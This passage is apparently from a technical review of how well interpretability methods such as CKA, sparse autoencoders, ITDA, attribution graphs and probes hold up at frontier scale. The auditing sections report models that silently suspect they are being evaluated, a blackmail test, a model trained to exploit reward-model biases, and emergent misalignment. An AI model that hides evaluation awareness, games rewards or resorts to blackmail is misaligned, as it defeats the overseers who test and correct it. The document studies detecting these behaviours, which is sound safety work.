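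More batches also cannot change what CKA measures. Nguyen and colleagues showed that when a single principal component holds most of the variance in each of two layers, CKA reflects little more than whether those two components agree. In their wide and deep image networks, large blocks of layers looked almost identical for this reason, and most of the similarity vanished when they removed the dominant component.

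A few unusual inputs could create such a component. Suppose one input in 10,000 produces activations 100 times as long as the rest in both layers. A sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including at least one such input. If it includes exactly one, standard CKA is close to 1 regardless of how the two layers represent the other 999 inputs.

### How many dimensions a layer uses

Activations rarely vary equally in every direction. The participation ratio estimates how many directions matter. If λ_i is the variance along the i-th principal component,

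participation ratio = (sum of λ_i)² / (sum of λ_i²)

Three equal variances give 3, while variances of 10, 1 and 1 give 144/102, or 1.4.

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, showed that small samples make this number too low. For P inputs and Q neurons, under simplifying assumptions, the average of 1/estimate is about

1/P + 1/Q + 1/(true value)

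A researcher who records every neuron in a layer can drop the 1/Q. The table compares two such layers.

| Inputs | Estimate if true value is 200 | Estimate if true value is 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 167 | 667 |
| 10,000 | 196 | 1,667 |

With 100 inputs, a tenfold difference in dimension between layers looks like a difference of about 40%. Ranking the layers by dimension still gives the right order, but any claim about how many dimensions they use would be wrong.

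The correction again leaves out products that use the same input or neuron twice. Chun and colleagues tested it on a Llama 3 model of width 4,096, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected estimate was much too low but still rose towards the middle layers and then fell. The corrected estimate hardly depended on the number of sentences and revealed finer differences between layers. It is still slightly biased because it is a ratio of two unbiased estimates.

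Sampling also distorts the full list of variances, called the spectrum. With 1,000 inputs, a layer of width 16,384 can have at most 999 variances above zero. The distortion remains even with four times as many inputs as dimensions. In that case, the Marchenko–Pastur law of random matrix theory implies that a layer with equal variance in every direction will appear to have variances from 0.25 to 2.25 times the true one. A researcher could mistake this spread for structure the model has learned.

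The participation ratio also gives a more realistic figure for the bias in CKA. If activations follow a normal distribution with unequal variances, the ratio replaces d in the chance formula. A layer of width 16,384 with a participation ratio of 200 would score 0.17 by chance on 1,000 inputs, rather than the 0.94 calculated from its full width. But width still matters in trained networks. Using 1,024 images and two families of image models, Gröger and colleagues found that the CKA score two networks could reach with shuffled images rose with their combined width (a correlation of 0.88).

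### Too few neurons

Sampling neurons causes an error in the opposite direction. In *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025), the authors showed that CKA corrected only for the number of inputs is too low by a factor of about

1 / √[ (1 + (γ_X − 1)/Q_X) · (1 + (γ_Y − 1)/Q_Y) ]

where γ is each layer's participation ratio and Q is the number of neurons sampled from it. Two identical populations with 300 dimensions should have a CKA of 1, but with 200 neurons from each the formula gives 0.40. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) also found that small samples of neurons lead to underestimates.

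Neuroscientists can rarely avoid this problem, since they record only a fraction of a brain region. An interpretability researcher with an open model can record every neuron, but might keep a random subset of coordinates to save storage. If two layers each have a participation ratio of 300 and their true CKA is 0.9, keeping 1,000 coordinates from each would lower the measured CKA to about 0.7. Chun and colleagues' new estimator also leaves out products of a neuron with itself, and in simulations it recovered the true value even from small samples of neurons.

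No estimator of CKA can be exactly unbiased, as Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, proved. They study a related measure without CKA's division, the average squared difference between the two centred tables after dividing each by its number of neurons. This squared distance does have an unbiased estimator, with a variance of at most

C · (D² · ε + ε²), where ε = 1/M + 1/N_X + 1/N_Y

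Here D is the true distance, M is the number of inputs, N_X and N_Y are the numbers of neurons, and C is a constant that depends on how extreme the activations can be. The complexity of the inputs doesn't affect the rate.

With 1,000 inputs and 100 neurons per network, ε is 0.021. Ten times as many inputs would lower it only to 0.0201, but ten times as many neurons would lower it to 0.003. Xiong and colleagues therefore recommend using similar numbers of both. In their tests on four image networks and six brain recordings, balanced samples gave similarity rankings about as good as or better than samples with ten times as many inputs alone or neurons alone. The drawback is that the distance, unlike CKA, depends on scale, so doubling one layer's activations changes it.

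### A published conclusion that changed

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models' representations converge as the models improve, even between text and image models. Part of their evidence was that CKA between language and image models rose with the language model's ability. They used 1,024 captioned images, and the models' widths ranged from about a fifth of that number to eight times it.

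They also reported the highest score over all pairs of layers. Deeper models have more pairs, so a high score by chance is more likely. Two models with 126 layers each, for example, have 15,876 pairs.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for width and depth together. They shuffled the captions hundreds of times, took the highest score over all layer pairs each time, and set a threshold τ that only 5% of shuffles exceed. The calibrated score is

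(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if this is negative

In the earlier example with a width of 768, the estimate is 0.58, the chance value is 0.43 and the true CKA is 0.25. Using the chance value as τ gives (0.58 − 0.43)/0.57 ≈ 0.26, which matches the true value apart from rounding. With 200 shuffles, the correction takes about 20 milliseconds per layer pair on an old graphics card, because shuffling only reorders the tables.

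The next table shows how strongly each measure rose with language ability across 204 pairs of models, as a correlation.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Corrected CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Shared nearest neighbours (10 per input) | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Correcting CKA for sample size alone left its correlation with ability at 0.65, so the search over layers probably explains much of the rest. Every pair of models was still more similar than chance. Only the evidence that CKA rises with ability weakened, and a moderate correlation remains with standard CKA.

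Shared nearest neighbours finds the ten inputs closest to a given input in each model and measures how much the two sets overlap, averaged over inputs. With n inputs, the overlap expected by chance is only about 10/n whatever the models' width, so calibration barely changes the score. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are close together, but not on overall geometry.

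Two later papers dispute that conclusion. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) linked all the inputs into one network for each model, using the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that two models shared. This overlap reflects global structure, yet it also rose with ability after calibration. Agreement weakened at both local and global scales when the distances had to match as well. So agreement may depend on whether a measure compares relationships or exact distances, rather than on whether it compares local or global structure.

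Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, instead enlarged the sample. Between one image model and one language model, the overlap among ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 captioned images to 0.008 with 15 million. The overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours was set to 1% of the sample. Pairs of models of the same type kept their agreement as the sample grew.

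A better formula wouldn't remove this drop, because the nearest neighbours themselves change as the sample grows. Among 1,024 images, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be some other vehicle, and it can be the same one for both models. Among millions, the image model's closest match may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption that names the same make. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but not fine detail. A neighbour score therefore means little without the sample size and the number of neighbours, and *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) warns that scores with different settings are hard to compare.

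## What has been checked at frontier size?

Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on three billion tokens of activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a one-trillion-parameter model. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* shows that the SAE's features can steer the model's reasoning. It doesn't report how accurately the SAE reconstructs activations, or how many of the same features a second training run would find. Researchers may therefore have run a method on a much larger model than any on which they have checked its accuracy.

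### The largest run and the largest check

| Method | Largest model it has run on | Largest model with a check | What the check used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimates of patching | Claude Opus 4.6 (size unpublished) | 32 billion | Exact patching |
| Circuits from edge scores | 8 billion | 124 million | Exact effect of each edge |
| Influence functions | At least 52 billion | 7 billion | Retraining without one passage |
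| Sparse autoencoders | 1 trillion | 8 billion | A second run with a new seed |
| ITDA dictionaries | 405 billion | 2 billion | SAEs for the same model |
| k-means on activations | 32 billion | None known | – |

The largest check on gradient estimates, by Zhang and colleagues, covered only three of the 64 layers in Qwen3-32B, with 10 prompts for the name task, 31 for factual recall and 40 for subject–verb agreement. For circuits, the largest model checked depends on what counts as a check. Rai and colleagues tested whole circuits in an 8-billion-parameter model, but Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effects of individual edges only for GPT-2 Small.

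Grosse and colleagues ran influence functions on models with up to 52 billion parameters in 2023, more than seven times the size of the largest model in the retraining tests. SAEs have no exact reference, so the closest substitute is a second SAE trained with a different seed. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* trained ten SAEs on Llama 3.1 70B, using five seeds for each of two designs, so seed comparisons are feasible at that size. However, each SAE saw only five million activations, compared with three billion for Kimi.

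Researchers don't always have to approximate when a model is large. The logit lens applies a model's final step to an intermediate activation to see which token the model would predict at that point. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) ran it on models with up to 70 billion parameters by splitting the work across several processors. Goodfire also collected Kimi's actual activations, rather than approximations of them. A server with eight processors collected 14,000 a second, so ten servers needed about six hours. Goodfire approximated only when it chose a sample of text and trained the SAE.

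### A dictionary built from activations

Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA) avoids most of the cost of training a dictionary. An SAE learns its directions gradually, whereas ITDA picks them from the activations as it reads them:

1. Start with a small dictionary of common activations, each scaled to length 1.
2. Rebuild each new activation by matching pursuit. Choose the dictionary entry with the largest dot product, subtract the part of the activation that lies along it, and repeat with the remainder for a fixed number of steps.
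3. If the squared length of the final remainder is above a threshold τ, add the activation to the dictionary. Otherwise discard it.
4. Remove duplicates at the end.

Suppose the dictionary contains only (1, 0), each activation may use one entry, and the threshold τ is 0.2. The first activation, (0.9, 0.3), leaves a remainder of (0, 0.3). Its squared length is 0.09, which is below τ, so ITDA discards the activation. The second, (0.6, 0.8), leaves a remainder with squared length 0.64, so ITDA adds it to the dictionary. The third, (0.5, 0.9), is close to this new entry and leaves only 0.02, so ITDA discards it. If the third had arrived before the second, ITDA would have added the third instead. ITDA labels each entry with the text it came from, so a different order can give the same region a different label.

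This rule protects rare patterns better than a k-means coreset does. A coreset limits the error in the total cost, so it can lose a small group. ITDA applies its threshold to each activation separately, so a pattern that occurs once enters the dictionary if the existing entries reconstruct it poorly. The pattern has to be in the sample, though, and ITDA usually processes only about a million tokens. A concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens has a 1% chance of appearing in such a sample.

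*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* reports that the method is 100 times faster than training an SAE, mainly because it needs about 1% of the data. But on GPT-2 Small, it reports an average of 8 minutes for an ITDA dictionary and two to eight hours for an SAE, which implies a speedup of only 15 to 60 times.

On two small Pythia models, replacing activations with ITDA's reconstructions generally preserved the model's predictions better than using reconstructions from ReLU SAEs, but less well than using those from TopK SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B, ITDA did substantially worse than the available SAEs, which had been trained on hundreds of millions of tokens.

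There are no such measurements for the large Llama models, because collecting the activations for a benchmark would have taken too much compute. The dictionary for one layer of Llama 3.1 70B has 17,939 entries, and the paper describes three hand-picked ones. One responds to the word "How" and another to expressions of surprise. The third comes from the token "a" in a passage about homework help and responds to offers of help with studying, so its label alone would mislead a researcher. These examples show that ITDA can find meaningful directions in a 70-billion-parameter model, but not what share of the dictionary's entries are meaningful.

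### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces one output of a model back through the features that led to it. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in 2025, in *Circuit Tracing*. It works as follows:

1. Train a stand-in for the model's neuron layers, which predicts each layer's output from a sparse set of features.
2. Run a prompt through the model. Fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at the values they take, and add whatever the stand-in gets wrong at each layer as a constant, called an error term.
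3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to the input of every later feature. With the quantities from step 2 fixed, these contributions add up exactly.
4. Prune the graph by removing the features and connections that contribute least to the output.

Suppose a feature's input is 2.0, of which 1.1 comes from earlier feature A, 0.5 from feature B, 0.2 from the prompt's tokens and 0.2 from error terms. Pruning everything except A and B leaves 80% of the input explained. The unexplained share grows with each step in a chain. If error terms supply 10% of the input at each of five successive steps, only 59% (0.9⁵) of the effect traces back to features.

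The error terms also make the stand-in's output identical to the model's on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the graph is right. A fairer test leaves them out. In an 18-layer research model, the best stand-in without error terms predicted the same next token as the model on about half of a varied set of prompts. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph also can't show why a head attended to one word and not another.

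Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude Haiku 3.5 in 2025 and reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In their best-known example, the model completed a rhyming couplet. The graph contained features for "rabbit" at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second, which suggested that it had already planned the rhyme. When they suppressed those features in the real model, it ended the second line with "habit" instead. This result supports the claim about this poem without relying on the stand-in, but it is not evidence about the three quarters of prompts without a useful graph.

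### Tools for auditing closed models

Anthropic has since used a different tool, the natural language autoencoder, to audit its models before release. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together to reconstruct activations. The first copy turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and the second rebuilds the activation from that text alone. The trained pairs recover 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

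The text often contains false statements about the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a source that the passage didn't mention. Statements were right more often when they described general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred across several tokens. Researchers can check claims about a prompt by reading it, but they need other evidence to check claims about what the model believes.

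Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used several kinds of evidence on Claude Opus 4.6:

- **Editing the text.** For the same couplet, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words, and turned the edit into a change to the activation. The intervention worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.
- **Editing a belief.** A system prompt revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers more common than a random change to the activation did. The edit didn't mention odd answers, so it can't have worked just by promoting the words it contained.
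- **Looking for the cause in the training data.** An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations suggested that it took the user to be a native Russian speaker. Researchers then found training examples that paired translated English prompts with untranslated answers.
- **Attribution graphs.** When a faulty tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Both methods indicated that it had calculated the answer before calling the tool.

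The training data is the most convincing of these checks because it doesn't depend on any reading of the model's activations. The attribution graph is weaker confirmation because its estimates come from gradients, so two approximate methods agreed with no exact intervention to check them against.

The use most relevant to safety was detecting when the model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. The researchers read explanations at 50 random tokens in each response and flagged the response if any explanation mentioned an evaluation. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 actual evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

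If the suspicion shows up in only 1% of a response's tokens, a sample of 50 tokens misses it 61% of the time. This probably explains why, on a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method flagged fewer responses than a reader of the model's own words would. False alarms also accumulate across the sample, so an error rate of 0.1% per token would wrongly flag about 5% of responses. The researchers recommend using the figures only to compare tests.

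Researchers can test a tool against a known answer by planting a flaw in a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an AI agent to find the hidden motive in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit known biases in its reward system. Agents with the new tool could find the cause without access to the training data, while SAEs didn't reliably help. Explanations from a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned the reward system's biases, but those from a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned only individual symptoms, so an auditor who examined only the later layer might have missed the cause.

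### Probes and features in system cards

In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the new model's abilities and risks, Anthropic used probes to look for emotions that the model represents but doesn't express. Each probe is a direction in the model's activations associated with an emotion. On 450 questions about the model's own circumstances, correlations between the probe readings and another model's ratings of the written answers ranged from 0.18 to 0.46. Even at 0.46, one measure accounts for only 21% of the variation in the other.

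A low correlation could mean that the probes are inaccurate or that the model represents emotions it doesn't express, and the comparison doesn't show which. In one answer, the depression probe read two standard deviations above its average, but the judge rated the expressed emotion 1.2 out of 10. The answer described an emotion without displaying it, so the probe may just have responded to the subject.

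Steering provides better evidence. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the card, adding directions for positive emotions made destructive actions more common, and adding those for negative emotions made them less common. Accuracy on labelled data can't replace this test. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) compared two probes for different traits, built on the same SAE. They predicted 79.5% and 79.2% of the variation in their labels, but only the second changed the model's behaviour when used for steering.

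OpenAI studied why training a model on a narrow set of bad answers can make it misbehave more widely. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a dictionary of 2.1 million features from the middle layer of GPT-4o. Steering with a "toxic persona" feature could cause or reduce the misbehaviour, so the claim that this feature affects misbehaviour doesn't depend on whether another dictionary would contain it.

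### Smaller and earlier stand-ins

OpenAI trained that dictionary on the base version of GPT-4o, using ordinary documents, and then applied it to chat conversations with later versions. Anthropic trained its SAE for Mythos Preview on a snapshot taken partway through the final stages of the model's training. Both companies therefore relied on findings from one version applying to another. Successful steering in the later version confirms that an individual feature still works there, but steering can't reveal a concept the model learned after the snapshot, because the dictionary has no direction for that concept.

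Some conclusions from smaller models also hold in larger ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 plans the rhyme "rabbit" in advance, as Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude Haiku 3.5. The comparison covers one prompt in one model family, and the two studies used different methods.

Researchers can use ITDA to roughly measure how much two models have in common by comparing which pieces of text enter each model's dictionary. Different training runs of the same GPT-2 architecture had Jaccard indices of 0.56 to 0.59, while GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium had indices of 0.46 to 0.47. If the dictionaries are equally large, they share about 73% of their entries in the first case and 64% in the second. The overlap was therefore only moderately lower between model sizes than between training runs. Part of that difference may come from dictionary size, since the comparison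 pooled all layers and GPT-2 Medium has twice as many as GPT-2 Small.

The usual practice of steering a model from the first token of its response did not carry over to DeepSeek R1, a model with 671 billion parameters that reasons at length before it answers. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* reports that steering failed until R1 had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". Very strong steering also sometimes returned R1 to its original behaviour before its text became incoherent.

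In both of Goodfire's examples, steering worked at strengths of 5 to 7 on a scale up to 10. A researcher who tried only 3 and 10 would have concluded that the features had no effect. Goodfire hadn't seen these patterns in non-reasoning models, but it hadn't studied this systematically. The cause may be R1's training rather than its size, in which case a small reasoning model would be a better stand-in for R1 than a large non-reasoning one.

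Few outsiders can repeat such experiments, because R1 is hard to run. Goodfire's *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37* therefore includes databases of the texts that activate each feature most strongly. The databases make the features easy to browse, but labels based only on the strongest examples tend not to describe a feature's weaker activations.

### Quantised copies

A quantised copy of a model has the same structure but stores each weight with fewer bits. At four bits per weight, Kimi K3 would take up 1.4 terabytes, compared with 5.6 at sixteen bits.

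Storing weights in fewer bits greatly increases the rounding error. Suppose that a row of weights lies between −1 and 1, with a typical size of 0.3. Four bits allow 16 evenly spaced values, 0.133 apart. The typical rounding error is the spacing divided by √12, which is 0.038, or 13% of a typical weight. With eight bits, the error is 0.8%. If the rounding errors are independent, the input to a neuron has about the same relative error as the weights. Practical methods reduce the error by giving each small group of weights its own range.

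Small errors can still change which parts of a mixture-of-experts model are active. Kimi K3 uses only the 16 highest-scoring experts for each token. If the 16th expert scores 2.01 and the 17th scores 2.00, a shift of 0.02 is enough to swap them. The token then passes through different neurons, so a claim about a neuron in the dropped expert fails, even if the model's answer hardly changes.

To test a quantised copy, a researcher can run it and the original on the same few thousand tokens and count how often both route a token to the same experts. The researcher can also use exact patching on a few important components in both models and compare the effects. If the developer serves the model in four bits, the full-precision version is the approximation to be checked against the four-bit one.

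### How errors grow with the model

Experts also create a problem for gradient estimates. Patching a component can make a later layer choose a different expert, but a gradient treats the current choice as fixed, so it misses the effect of the switch. Neither Zhang and Wang nor Zhang and colleagues tested a model with experts, so the accuracy they measured may not apply to most frontier-sized models, even if it doesn't decline with size.

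Width is less of a concern for clustering than for standard CKA, which gives wide layers high similarity scores even when they are unrelated. In clustering, neither the size of a k-means coreset nor the number of dimensions a random projection needs depends on width.

Having more components creates more opportunities for a large random error, but this effect grows slowly. If the errors of N estimates follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the largest overestimate is on average at most

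σ · √(2 ln N)

This is 4.6σ for GPT-2 Small's 36,864 neurons and 5.6σ for the 6.7 million in Llama 3 405B. A neuron with an effect of 10σ stands out in either model. Neurons near a cutoff are a bigger problem, because the gaps between neighbouring scores shrink as more neurons share the same range.

Corrections that use a random sample hold up well as the number of components grows. Guided-AP estimates the typical error in a layer from the median of 64 exact measurements. Zhang and colleagues' analysis implies that, with n measurements, the chance of this median falling outside the middle 2t of all the errors is at most

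2 · e^(−2nt²)

For n = 64 and t = 0.17, this is 5%, so the sample median lies between the 33rd and 67th percentiles at least 95% of the time, whether the layer has 14,336 neurons, as in Gemma 2 9B, or 53,248, as in Llama 3 405B. On Qwen3-32B, exactly measuring only the largest estimates took 6 to 15 times as long as Guided-AP to reach the same accuracy.

Finding rare concepts takes more data, however accurate the method is. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens has a 5% chance of being absent from Goodfire's three billion tokens, but a 99.5% chance of being absent from a sample of five million. Training settings also affect which rare features count as dead. In OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4o, a feature counts as dead after 10 million tokens without activity, compared with about 164,000 in Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments. Under OpenAI's setting, a feature for a concept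 that occurs once in a million tokens would almost never count as dead, but one for a concept that occurs once in 100 million would count as dead about 90% of the time.

### Trends from two or three models

Many apparent trends with model size are based on too few models to extrapolate to a trillion parameters. For example, relevance patching's correlation with exact effects on neuron layers fell from 0.981 in a Qwen2 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.622 in one with 7 billion. If the correlation kept falling by the same amount with each tenfold increase in size, it would reach about −0.05 at a trillion. In GPT-2, it fell only from 0.992 in Small to 0.956 in Large, and the same calculation gives 0.81.

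Guided-AP's results for two Qwen3 models don't show a consistent trend either. From 14 to 32 billion parameters, its advantage over measuring only the largest estimates fell from 24% to 17% on the name task but rose from 12% to 18% on factual recall and from 11% to 14% on agreement. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used three models, but they trained the tool for each with a different amount of compute and warn against treating the results as a comparison of sizes.

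Results from a larger set of models can still be hard to interpret. Zhang and Wang chose some of their main test cases because theory predicted high, low or intermediate error for them, so differences between those cases don't isolate the effect of size. One of the better-supported trends comes from inneratom-ai's analysis of 23 open models, in which the largest Gemma 3 model needed far more neurons per token than the smallest, but that analysis didn't test whether approximate methods become less accurate as models grow.
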